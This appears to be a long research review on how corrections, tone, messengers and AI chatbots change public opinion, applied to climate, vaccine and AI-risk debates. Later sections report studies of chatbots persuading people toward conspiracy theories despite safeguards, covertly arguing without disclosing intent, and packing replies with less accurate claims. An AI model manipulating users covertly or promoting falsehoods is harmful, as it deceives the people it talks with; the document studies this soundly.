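A meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy (2018) combined the results of 65 studies and found that corrections had a moderate average effect on belief, equivalent to a correlation of 0.35. The correlation was 0.48 for claims that researchers had invented, such as what a closet contained, but only 0.14 for false claims that people might have encountered in real life and 0.15 for political claims. Nyhan warns that even these figures may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish successful experiments.

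A false claim usually still affects people's reasoning even after a successful correction. Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies of this "continued influence effect" and found that people who had read a false claim and its correction reasoned slightly differently from people who had read neither. Corrections were less effective when a credible source had made the claim, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction came long after the claim.

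Studies disagree about how quickly the benefit fades. Porter and Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom in 2020, and could still detect most of the effects more than two weeks later. John Carey and colleagues corrected false claims about COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada, and found that the gains had disappeared by the next round of interviews, weeks later, even among people who had read several fact-checks. The results may differ because people kept hearing about the pandemic from other sources, whereas few would have heard the claims in Porter and Wood's study again.

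A correction can lose its effect when people keep repeating the false claim. Barack Obama published his full birth certificate in April 2011 to answer the false claim that he was born outside the United States. Nyhan reports that belief in his American birth rose immediately but had fallen back to its old level by 2012. In 2015, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

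Many corrections never reach the people who need them. According to Nyhan, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website in the weeks before the 2016 election also read the fact-check. An experiment shows the correction to everyone in the treatment group, so its result is roughly an upper limit on what a public campaign would achieve.

### What makes a correction work

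The best-supported advice is to replace a false explanation with a true one. In their 1994 experiments, Johnson and Seifert told some readers that the closet was empty and that there was evidence of arson. These readers mentioned the paint and gas no more often than people who had never heard of them. Later researchers have rarely removed a false explanation's influence completely, but Kan and colleagues found that an alternative explanation reduced it in all three of their studies. In some conditions, an alternative combined with an explicit restatement of the false claim eliminated it.

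Corrections also work better when they explain why a claim is untrue. Psychologists call a bare denial a retraction, and one that includes an explanation a refutation. A retraction of the mistaken belief that AI can only do what people program it to do would be that this is a myth. A refutation would add that engineers don't write a language model's behaviour line by line, but train the model on enormous amounts of text, and so can't predict everything it will do. In the case of the drone, people who are told only that there was no such test are left wondering why a colonel described one, which the explanation that it was a thought experiment answers.

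Ecker and colleagues recommend stating the fact, warning that a false claim is coming, repeating the claim once, explaining what is wrong with it, and then restating the fact. This partly reverses the old advice never to repeat a falsehood, because people need to know which belief to revise. They add that simple language and clear graphics help, and that the audience's trust in whoever delivers the correction matters.

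Correcting a claim is harder in a live debate, because the audience hears a persuasive opponent and the reply comes minutes later at best. Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch (2019) studied this in six experiments with 1,773 people. Participants followed a discussion in which a science denier argued, for example, against vaccination. An advocate for science then gave a topic rebuttal, a technique rebuttal, both or neither. A topic rebuttal answers with facts, such as a vaccine's safety record. A technique rebuttal shows how the argument misleads. For example, if the denier objects that no vaccine is 100% safe, the advocate points out that no medical product could meet that standard.

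The denier did the most damage to people's attitudes and intentions when nobody replied. Each kind of rebuttal reduced the damage, and using both was no better than using one. Neither backfired, even among groups the researchers had expected to resist, such as American conservatives. But rebuttals usually didn't undo all the damage, so an advocate may do better to decline a debate if that keeps the denier from getting an audience, though declining is the worst choice if the debate will happen anyway.

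Technique rebuttals are attractive because the same tricks turn up on many subjects, so an advocate can learn to recognise them without knowing every fact. But they depend on the argument really being a trick. Asking for evidence does not in itself set an impossible standard, whether a sceptic wants evidence that AI could escape human control or a worried researcher wants evidence from a company that its model is safe.

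### Conversations with an AI

Most corrections give everybody the same text, though people believe the same falsehood for different reasons. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to respond to each person's reasons. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that the government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Participants described the theory and the evidence that convinced them, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which was instructed to persuade them that the theory was wrong. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the same model.

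The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. This was surprising because many psychologists had considered such beliefs almost immune to evidence. About a quarter of participants ended up below the midpoint of the scale. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

To find out why, the same team ran a 2025 study in which they instructed the model to persuade people in different ways. The effect largely vanished when the model could not use facts and evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert. These conversations worked about as well as the others, so people were not simply deferring to a machine they thought was neutral. Both results fit a meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues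 (2017), who found that false beliefs last longer when people have thought up reasons to support them. Unlike a leaflet, a model can prompt people for those reasons and answer each one in detail.

The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In a study released in January 2026, Costello and colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The model argued against the theory in some conversations and for it in others, and it raised belief about as much as it lowered it. The standard model's safeguards did little to prevent the increase. A further conversation could reverse it, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it less able to promote the theories. Tailored, detailed arguments can therefore persuade people whether or not the conclusion is true, though true conclusions have some advantage.

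Participants in all these studies had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it, and nobody has shown that committed believers would seek one out.

### Before, during or after

A correction can come before people see a false claim, while they are reading it, or afterwards. Correcting it beforehand is called inoculation, which means warning people about a misleading argument and answering it in advance, in the hope that they will resist it later. A label on a post is one way to correct a claim while people are reading it.

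Two climate studies from 2017 made inoculation look promising. In one, Sander van der Linden and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,167 Americans, using a petition that claims more than 31,000 scientists reject the evidence for human-caused warming. A message saying that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised people's estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. The petition alone lowered their estimates by 9 points, and seeing both left them almost unchanged. When people also read a brief warning before the petition that some groups try to mislead the public, they kept about 6.5 points of the gain. They kept 13 points when a more detailed warning explained that less than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science and that the names included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls.

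John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker used the same petition but never mentioned it in their inoculation. They showed people an old cigarette advertisement that cited thousands of doctors, and explained how the tobacco industry had used fake experts. Among people who did not get this preparation, the petition most influenced those who strongly favoured free markets, and so pushed opinion further apart. The inoculation removed this polarizing effect.

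Warnings also help in the laboratory. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people relied less on a retracted claim after a warning that described the continued influence effect in detail. A general reminder that the media don't always check facts had a smaller effect. With anti-vaccine conspiracy theories, the timing of the correction may be decisive. *Addressing Parental Vaccine Hesitancy towards Childhood Vaccines in the United States*, a review, cites an experiment in which counterarguments made people more willing to vaccinate only if they came before the conspiracy theory.

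Other studies suggest that corrections work better after people have seen a claim than before. Nadia Brashier and colleagues (2021) showed people 36 true and false news headlines, with a "true" or "false" label just before, alongside or just after each one. A control group saw no labels. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without labels. Labels shown afterwards reduced mistakes by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for labels shown alongside the headline and 5.7% for labels shown beforehand. Perhaps people remember the answer better if they form their own opinion before learning whether they were right. Walter and Murphy's meta-analysis found a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.38 for corrections after exposure and 0.16 for warnings before it.

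In the largest test of climate inoculation, Tobia Spampatti and colleagues (2024) gave 6,816 people in 12 countries one of six kinds of preparation, or none, before showing them real disinformation about climate science and policy. The disinformation weakened belief in climate change (an effect size of −0.16), worsened feelings about climate action (−0.33) and reduced the effort people put into a task that benefited the environment (−0.24). The preparation gave almost no protection on any of these measures.

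These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers tested different things. Van der Linden's detailed message refuted the exact petition people were about to see. In the 12-country study, the preparation was more general, such as asking people to think about accuracy, trust in scientists or the benefits of climate action, and participants then saw a series of claims. Brashier's labels contained no argument, so people who saw them beforehand had learned nothing they could use against the headline.

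The studies also measured different things. Van der Linden told people that 97% of scientists agree on climate change and shortly afterward asked them how many do. That answer is far easier to change than a general belief in climate change or efforts to address it. Brashier waited a week and tested memory for particular headlines. Ecker and colleagues mention a climate study in which factual corrections worked better after the false claim than before it, while explanations of the claim's misleading logic worked equally well at either time.

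A sensible rule is to inoculate people when a particular misleading argument is clearly coming and a specific answer is ready, and otherwise to correct false claims once they have spread. Inoculation comes too late for most people who have already heard a claim. It can also create distrust of accurate information. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed several experiments on inoculation games, which teach people to spot fake news, and found that players had mostly become more suspicious of all news, including true news. This risk matters for AI because each side could warn the public against the other's arguments, including the good ones, before anyone has heard them.

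### From accurate beliefs to support and action

A correction may change a belief without changing the attitudes connected to it. During the 2016 campaign, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood corrected Donald Trump's claims about rising crime. Both his supporters and Clinton's became more accurate about crime, but his supporters liked him no less. Nyhan notes that people often accept a fact and then interpret it to suit their politics, for example by changing whom they blame.

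Actions are even harder to change. Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues (2017), in *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents*, gave 585 parents either a correction about the MMR vaccine or a text about feeding birds. The correction made parents less likely to believe that vaccines have serious side effects, but no less likely to believe that the vaccine causes autism. It did not change whether parents who already viewed vaccines favourably planned to vaccinate. The 2014 trial had changed the belief about autism but still lowered intentions to vaccinate among the most doubtful parents.

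Sometimes belief and support do move together. Nyhan cites evidence that when an experiment strengthens people's belief in climate change, they also become more supportive of policies against it. Schmid and Betsch's rebuttals protected people's intentions as well as their attitudes. Whether a correction changes support may depend partly on whether the false belief was the reason for the opposition. If Ruth opposes inspections of AI companies only because she thinks AI can't do anything its programmers didn't intend, correcting that mistake could change her mind. It probably won't if her real reason is distrust of the government.

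Because corrections to the public achieve so little by themselves, Nyhan recommends pressuring the people who spread false claims. In one field experiment, researchers sent some American state legislators letters reminding them that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Those legislators were less likely than others to make claims that fact-checkers or journalists challenged.

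## Experiments on tone and on who delivers the message

In most of these experiments, the corrections were calm and came from a neutral or unidentified source. By contrast, people who argue about AI in public are often angry or alarmed, and their audience usually knows which side they are on. Researchers have tested how much tone and speaker matter, mostly on topics other than AI.

Tone can affect the target of a message and the onlookers differently. A person insulted online may hold their view more firmly, while thousands of others read the exchange and form their own view of it. Researchers have to measure the two effects separately, because a campaigner who mainly wants to persuade the onlookers may not care how the target reacts.

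### Rude comments and their readers

Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014) ran the best-known experiment on onlookers, reported in *The “Nasty Effect”*. They and a science writer wrote a balanced blog post about nanosilver, tiny silver particles that kill bacteria but may contaminate water. They chose nanotechnology because most people know little about it and have to form an opinion on the spot. Half the participants saw polite comments below the post, while the other half saw the same comments with insults added, such as one calling anybody who missed the technology's benefits an idiot.

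Rude comments pushed readers further apart. Among people already wary of nanotechnology, 43% of those who read polite comments thought its risks were low and 46% thought they were high, according to Scientific American's *More on rudeness, civility, and the care and feeding of online conversations* (2013). Among those who read rude comments, 32% thought the risks were low and 52% thought they were high. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Trolls win* (2013), which gives the sample as 2,338 Americans, reports that highly religious readers were more likely than others to see the technology as risky when the comments were rude.

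Wary readers who saw rude comments turned against nanotechnology, but name-calling could also lower how risky readers thought it was, depending on their views beforehand. Brossard described the result more simply in a radio interview, WFDD's *Nasty Effect*, saying that people who saw the rude comments turned against the technology.

Everyone in the experiment saw comments, so it can compare a rude discussion with a polite one but can't show whether either is worse than no discussion. Brossard called the insults "quite tame", and harsher ones might have a larger effect. The author of the post also never joined the discussion. The *Scientific American* article suggests that readers might react differently if the author answered the commenters and objected to their tone.

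*Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020), a replication at the University of Zurich, randomly assigned 162 people to read about nanotechnology or nuclear power. Rudeness had no detectable effect on how people saw the risks of nanotechnology. It did affect how they saw the risks of nuclear power, but the effect depended on their existing attitudes. If the groups were equal in size, only about 40 people read each version of each text. With groups that small, chance alone could produce a difference of around 20 percentage points, which is larger than the shifts in the original study, so the replication could easily have missed a real effect.

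Rude supporters can harm their own cause. Lu and Tu (2024), in *The Impact of Comment Slant and Comment Tone on Digital Health Communication*, showed 522 Americans an invented post that encouraged people to wear masks against COVID-19. The comments below it were either for or against masks, and either polite or rude. Comments in favour of masks made people more willing to wear one, but rudeness weakened this benefit. Rudeness also seems to have hurt the case against masks, because opponents became more willing to wear one when they found no polite support for their view. Lu and Tu suggest that people use comments to judge how others received a post, and take angry ones as a sign that it persuaded nobody. They asked about intentions, so the study doesn't show whether behaviour changed.

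Heterodox Academy describes two experiments in which American partisans read online criticism of their political opponents. Criticism that demeaned the opponents increased readers' dislike of the other party. In the second experiment, which used a more representative sample, it also made readers more eager to avoid the other party's supporters.

In an experiment reported in *Incivility Diminishes Interest in What Politicians Have to Say*, people who read uncivil tweets by a politician were less interested in hearing more from that politician than people who read civil ones, and it made no detectable difference whether the politician belonged to the reader's own party. Supporters may still misjudge a message's tone. Lu and Tu cite research in which people rated rude comments they agreed with as civil.

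### Hostility towards the person addressed

In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu asked Americans to name a political issue they cared about deeply and state their position. A language model, either GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, then wrote arguments against that position. This let the researchers challenge each person's strongest views, where arguments seemed most likely to backfire.

Short, neutral counterarguments did not harden people's views on average in the first two experiments, though people did resist them. In the first experiment, about 25% of responses to opposing arguments disparaged the argument, compared with 9% of responses to supporting ones. The people who wrote these responses did not become more extreme or more certain, contrary to Taber and Lodge's expectation that arguing back would strengthen a person's position.

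In the third experiment, the model wrote a passionate but civil paragraph. People who read it moved half a point towards the other side on a seven-point scale, compared with people who read an unrelated text. The effect size was 0.26, and it was larger among people who knew more about politics.

The researchers then told the model to attack what the participant had said. For example, someone who wanted free public universities read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". In this fourth experiment, which had 2,017 participants, those who read an attack did harden, becoming more willing to defend their position in public and to make sacrifices for it. The effects were small, at 0.19 and 0.18 points on the researchers' scales.

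A fifth experiment with 1,922 people compared both tones directly. The civil argument lowered people's willingness to defend their position by 0.22 points, while the hostile one left it almost unchanged (−0.02). On this measure, the experiment shows only that hostility removed the benefit of arguing, which is still a good reason to be civil to someone you want to persuade. Wippell goes further in *What Drives Polarization*, a summary for a general audience, and describes the last two experiments as clear evidence that hostile arguments polarize people. The attacks came from no identifiable person, and an insult from a neighbour or a well-known opponent might hurt more.

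### Fear appeals

A warning can be civil and still frightening. A fear appeal describes a danger to persuade people to act on it, and critics have long argued that such messages make people avoid thinking about the danger. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined results from 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each study, one group saw a fear appeal and a comparison group saw a less frightening message or none.

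Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had an average effect size of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so a typical person who saw one would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average, and no support for the theory that a very frightening message works worse than a moderately frightening one.

Fear appeals worked better when they included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help. Frightening messages without such a statement were less effective but did not backfire, although some psychologists had predicted they would. Messages also worked better when they described the danger as both severe and likely to affect the reader personally. In one older study, for instance, women read how common breast cancer is and then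 that they were at risk too. Messages were also more effective when they recommended something people had to do only once, such as getting a vaccination, rather than a habit they had to keep up.

Individual fear appeals can still fail, as the photographs of sick children did in the 2014 vaccine trial. The meta-analysis provides little evidence about fear itself, because only 71 of the 248 studies measured how afraid people were. Its overall average combines measurements taken at different times, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, recommended against relying on fear alone and said that teaching people the skills to change their behaviour would usually work better.

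Warning people about extinction from AI is harder than promoting a vaccine, because people can protect themselves from measles with one appointment but can't make AI safe on their own. Someone giving the warning could ask people to write to their senators about inspections, but would also have to convince them that their letters might matter.

### Conversations without judgement

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman have tested a gentler approach, in which canvassers listen to people before trying to persuade them. For their first trial, published in 2016, they had 56 canvassers talk with voters in South Florida for about ten minutes each about discrimination against transgender people. The canvassers asked for each voter's opinion without criticising it, then asked the voter to describe being judged for being different and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences.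 A control group talked about recycling instead. Altogether, 501 voters took part.

The conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months. Velez and Liu give the size of the effect as 0.40 points on a scale, similar to the effect of their civil paragraph. Canvassers who were not transgender were as effective as those who were. Support for a law against discrimination also rose, and it remained higher after the researchers showed voters arguments against the law, a step few persuasion experiments include.

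Three larger trials, published in 2020, involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first, about unauthorized immigrants, some canvassers used only arguments, while others used the same arguments and also exchanged personal stories with the voter, without judging what the voter said. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. The conversations with stories reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months, but the effect size was only 0.08. The other two trials, about transgender people, had effect sizes of 0.08 and 0.04.

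The failure of arguments alone seems to contradict Coppock, who found that written arguments usually persuade people a little. Timing may explain the difference, since participants in survey experiments mostly answer within minutes, whereas Kalla and Broockman waited days or months, by which time a small effect could have faded. People may also feel more pressure to defend themselves when a stranger at the door makes an argument than when they read it on a screen.

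These effects last unusually long, but they are small, and a trained canvasser has to talk with each voter. The trials were also about prejudice against groups of people. A voter can remember being treated as an outsider and sympathise with an immigrant, but no obvious memory would help someone judge whether a machine could escape human control. Listening might still help by making the conversation feel less like a contest. Because the conversations were private, the trials can't show how onlookers would respond to the same manner in a televised debate.

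### Speakers from the audience's own party

Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) showed Americans corrections of misinformation about climate change and varied who made them. Corrections by Republicans did the most to persuade people that scientists agree about climate change, though the size of the effect depended on the reader's party.

Bayes' rule offers an explanation. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that climate change is a serious threat, which is odds of 0.25. She thinks a Democratic politician would warn about it 90% of the time if the threat is real and 80% of the time if it isn't. A Democrat's warning then has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 80, or about 1.1, and raises her estimate to only 22%. She thinks a Republican would give the same warning 20% of the time if the threat is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. That ratio is 4, so a Republican's warning raises her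 estimate to 50%. The Republican's warning is more informative because she didn't expect it, even if she feels no loyalty to the speaker.

Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tested Republican-friendly messengers outside a survey by running online video advertisements for a month in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included a retired Air Force general and a former Republican congressman. In a trial with 1,600 people, the videos raised Republicans' understanding of the existence, human causes and harms of climate change by several percentage points. This is good evidence that the campaign worked, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the speakers, because the trial didn't compare them with other people reading the same script.

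Sophia Pink and colleagues (2021) showed 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement of COVID-19 vaccination by Republican leaders, an endorsement by Democratic leaders, or a neutral text. Intentions to get vaccinated were 7% higher after the Republican endorsement than after the Democratic one, and 5.7% higher than after the neutral text. Compared with people who saw the neutral text, those who saw the Democratic endorsement had more negative views of the vaccine and were less likely to say they would encourage others to get vaccinated.

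The study measured intentions at one moment in 2021, and the mixed results of Baxter-King and colleagues suggest that its finding may not hold for other times or leaders. An endorsement from one's own side can help, but campaigners should test it before relying on it.

### Scientists as messengers

Learning how many scientists agree can also persuade people. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) recruited 10,527 people online in 27 countries for an experiment. They tested a message that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and a second message adding that scientists also agree that climate change is a crisis.

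| Outcome of the basic message | Effect size |
|---|---|
| More accurate estimates of scientists' agreement | 0.47 |
| Stronger beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| More worry | 0.05 (too small to be sure of) |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

People mostly learned from the message what scientists think. An effect of 0.47 puts the average reader above about 68% of the control group, compared with only 54% for an effect of 0.10. Adding the word "crisis" had no additional effect.

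The message worked better among people on the political right and people with little trust in climate scientists, probably because more of them had underestimated how much the scientists agree. This is encouraging, because Kahan's experiments had raised the fear that each side would count only its own experts. But climate scientists agree on the cause of warming, while prominent AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction. An honest message about AI could therefore report how many experts are worried, but not a consensus.

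Scientists who want a particular policy may fear that calling for it will make the public trust them less. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested this with 1,235 Americans. Each participant read one of six versions of a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of findings to a call for a specific policy. The scientist's credibility was just as high when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants as when he reported a finding. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. None of the posts changed trust in climate scientists as a group.

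Which policy a scientist advocates therefore seems to matter more than whether they advocate one. Nuclear power was controversial, and readers may also have been surprised that a climate scientist recommended it. But the experiment tested only a single post by an unknown scientist, and years of campaigning by someone famous might have a different effect.

Endorsing a politician can do more damage to trust. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and Floyd Zhang (2023) later told a random half of 4,260 Americans about it. Trump supporters who were told trusted *Nature* much less and were less likely to request its COVID-19 articles when offered them. The endorsement did little to change views of Biden or Trump. An AI researcher who calls for inspections may lose little trust, but one who does so while campaigning for a candidate could lose the trust of the other party's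 supporters on inspections as well as on the candidate.

### Arguments that contradict a party leader

Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) tested whether an argument can still persuade people when their party's leader disagrees with it. The experiment included 4,531 Americans and used 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues. Some participants read a message and some didn't. Some also learned that the leader of their own party, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, held the opposite view.

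The leaders' positions did affect what people thought, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments worked about as well when the leader disagreed as when the leader's view wasn't mentioned. People seemed to treat the two as separate pieces of information and to add them together. Invented figures show what this looks like:

| Support for a policy | Leader's view not mentioned | Leader opposes the policy |
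|---|---|---|
| No argument | 50% | 42% |
| Argument in favour | 55% | 47% |

The argument raises support by 5 percentage points in both columns. Where support fell from 50% to 47%, it would have fallen to 42% without the argument. A campaigner who saw only the fall to 47% might wrongly conclude that the argument had failed or backfired.

This result is hard to reconcile with James Druckman's 2013 experiment, in which people followed their party when they heard that the parties were polarized. Tappin and his co-authors tested far more issues and messages, so their result is less likely to depend on one topic, and it held across different groups of people. But their participants had to read the argument. Outside an experiment, people whose leader has already rejected a policy may never see the case for it, or may stop reading when they see who wrote it.

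Advocates can therefore expect less support when a leader opposes their position, and they may have reason to look for a better messenger, but on this evidence the leader's opposition isn't a reason to stop arguing.

### Conversations that defy party expectations

Benegal and Scruggs found that an unexpected speaker can make a correction more persuasive. In other circumstances, surprise may change how people feel about each other without changing their minds about the issue. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, described their position, and exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot that spoke as a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers randomly assigned whether the chatbot shared the participant's party and whether it agreed with their position.

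Participants rated how warmly they felt towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100. Before the conversation, they rated their own party 47.5 points above the other on average. Talking with a member of the other party who agreed with them narrowed this gap by 5.3 points compared with talking with a member of their own party who agreed, mainly because they felt warmer towards the other party. Talking with a member of their own party who disagreed narrowed it by 3.1 points relative to the same baseline, mainly because they felt colder towards their own party. Among Republicans, only talking with a member of the other party who agreed had a clear effect.

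Before the conversation, people thought the two parties stood 49.5 points apart on the issue. Talking with an opponent who agreed with them reduced this estimate by 9.6 points, and talking with an ally who disagreed reduced it by 4.6. Their own positions didn't measurably change in any version.

When 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later, nearly all the differences had disappeared, except that people who had talked to a disagreeing ally still saw themselves as further from their own party. People also enjoyed the surprising conversations less than conversations with an ally who agreed, so they might not seek them out.

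The results suggest that a Republican and a Democrat appearing together to support AI inspections could briefly reduce hostility between their supporters without changing support for inspections. A campaigner would have to choose between reducing hostility and raising support. Kim and colleagues used a chatbot so they could vary party and opinion independently, but real politicians who break with their party may face questions about their motives that a chatbot doesn't.

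### AI systems as persuaders

AI systems can now persuade people better than human experts can. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, so its advantage extended to behaviour as well as survey answers.

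An earlier study by Hackenburg and other colleagues (2025), with nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models, helps explain this ability. Models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, while tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The number of claims in a reply can therefore impress an audience even when some of them are wrong.

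A model's advantage depends partly on what people think of it. Politicians have started to accuse chatbots of political bias, and in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether such accusations make chatbots less persuasive. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as its supporters hope. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change that belief while staying truthful.

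Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party, while others saw no warning. The strongest version also showed Sam Altman with a politician from that party (Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

| | No warning | Strongest warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in agreement with the belief (scale of 0 to 4) | 1.20 | 0.86 |
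| Share who reversed their view completely | 34.4% | 22.1% |

The warning reduced persuasion by 28%. It worked in both parties, with no clear difference between them. A milder warning without the photograph had almost the same effect, while a general statement that AI models can be biased and that companies try to fix this reduced persuasion less.

People who had read the strongest warning wrote longer messages and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison had also considered that people might stop paying attention to a source they distrusted, but found little sign of it. They think motivated reasoning fits the result best, because people seemed to be defending their side. But a person who learns that a source is slanted also has good reason to question it more closely, so the transcripts don't rule out a Bayesian explanation.

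This only appears to conflict with Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's finding that arguments keep their force when a party leader disagrees. The leaders in their study took a position on the policy and said nothing about whoever made the argument, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning was about the source itself. Discrediting the speaker may therefore weaken an argument more than announcing that a leader disagrees, whether or not the accusation is fair. In disputes over AI risk, the accusation is easy to make because the companies that build the chatbots have a financial stake in what people conclude.

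In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared covert and open persuasion by a chatbot in a study of 3,160 people. In the covert version, the chatbot argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

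The covert chatbot also had fewer chances to argue, because it had to wait for the subject to come up, and it couldn't argue forcefully without revealing its purpose. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people resist covert arguments more strongly than open ones. It does suggest that a company trying to change its users' opinions about AI regulation would achieve little with occasional hints in conversations about other things, and far more by engaging them in an open argument.

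## How opinion moved in the climate, vaccine and nuclear disputes

The experiments on corrections, tone and messengers lasted from minutes to a few months. Public disputes can last for decades, and pollsters have followed several of them for most of that time. Their polls help show whether party leaders or the public divided first, which is one test of Zaller's claim that people take their opinions from leaders on their own side. The climate record fits that claim fairly well, the vaccine record fits it only in part, and the nuclear power record hardly fits it at all.

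### Climate: Congress divided before the public

Both American parties once supported environmental protection. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, recalls that the Senate passed amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1970 with no votes against. When Congress expanded the act in 1990, supporters included Mitch McConnell, later the Republican leader in the Senate, and Jim Inhofe, who co-sponsored the bill in the House. In 2015 Inhofe, by then chairman of the Senate's environment committee, tossed a snowball on the Senate floor to mock concern about global warming.

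Even in the 1970s, when the parties largely agreed on the environment, Democrats in Congress voted for environmental measures somewhat more often than Republicans. The sociologist Riley Dunlap writes in *Climate-Change Views*, a 2008 article for Gallup, that the difference became much more noticeable after Republicans won the House in 1994.

The public followed a few years later. From the early 1970s until the mid-1990s, Democrats were usually only about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to support more spending on the environment. That gap began to widen in the late 1990s, and the gap on climate change grew much larger. Since 1997, Gallup has asked Americans whether the effects of global warming have already begun:

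| Year | Democrats who say yes | Republicans who say yes | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46% | 47% | 1 point (Republicans higher) |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |

Democrats have moved nearly twice as far as Republicans on this question, although people often describe this history as Republicans turning away from climate science. Between 1997 and 2008, belief rose by 30 points among Democrats and fell by 6 among Republicans. Republican belief then dropped sharply in two years and has hardly changed since, while Democratic belief has risen further.

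Republicans moved further on what causes the warming. According to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, the share of Republicans who blame human activity fell from 52% in 2001 to 28% in 2026, while the Democratic share rose from 72% to 90%.

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,524 adults in March 2026 for *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). Three-quarters of Democrats and 21% of Republicans said that humans are causing climate change, a gap of 54 points, according to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026). The gap was 56 points on whether the federal government should do more. That gap has not fallen below 51 points in the decade that Pew has asked the question, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

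Some of the widening may come from people who changed party or from new voters replacing older ones, but neither is likely to explain a gap that grew by more than 30 points in 11 years.

### The autumn of 1997

*American Opinion on Global Warming*, published in *Resources*, describes how psychologists Jon Krosnick, Penny Visser and Allyson Holbrook were measuring opinion when the public began to divide over climate change in late 1997. The White House held a conference on climate change that October, and in December governments met in Kyoto to agree a treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions. Between the two meetings, President Clinton and Vice-President Al Gore argued for action, many prominent Republicans expressed doubt, and businesses and campaign groups paid for advertisements. The researchers interviewed 688 adults before this debate and a new sample of 725 after it.

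The national totals suggested that nothing had happened. Before the debate, 77% of Americans thought the world had been getting warmer, and afterwards 79% did. But people who identified strongly with a party had moved apart on every question in this table:

| Statement | Strong Democrats, before and after | Strong Republicans, before and after | Party gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world has been warming | 72% → 86% | 68% → 69% | 4 → 17 points |
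| The world will get warmer | 75% → 76% | 67% → 55% | 8 → 21 points |
| Government should limit air pollution by businesses | 88% → 93% | 84% → 80% | 4 → 13 points |
| Countries that receive US aid should have to cut pollution | 74% → 84% | 67% → 70% | 7 → 14 points |

Democrats' views shifted on past warming and Republicans' on future warming, while support for conditions on foreign aid rose in both parties. Opinion across the country also hardened a little. The share of people who were extremely or very sure of their views on global warming rose from 28% to 34%, and people stated those views more quickly.

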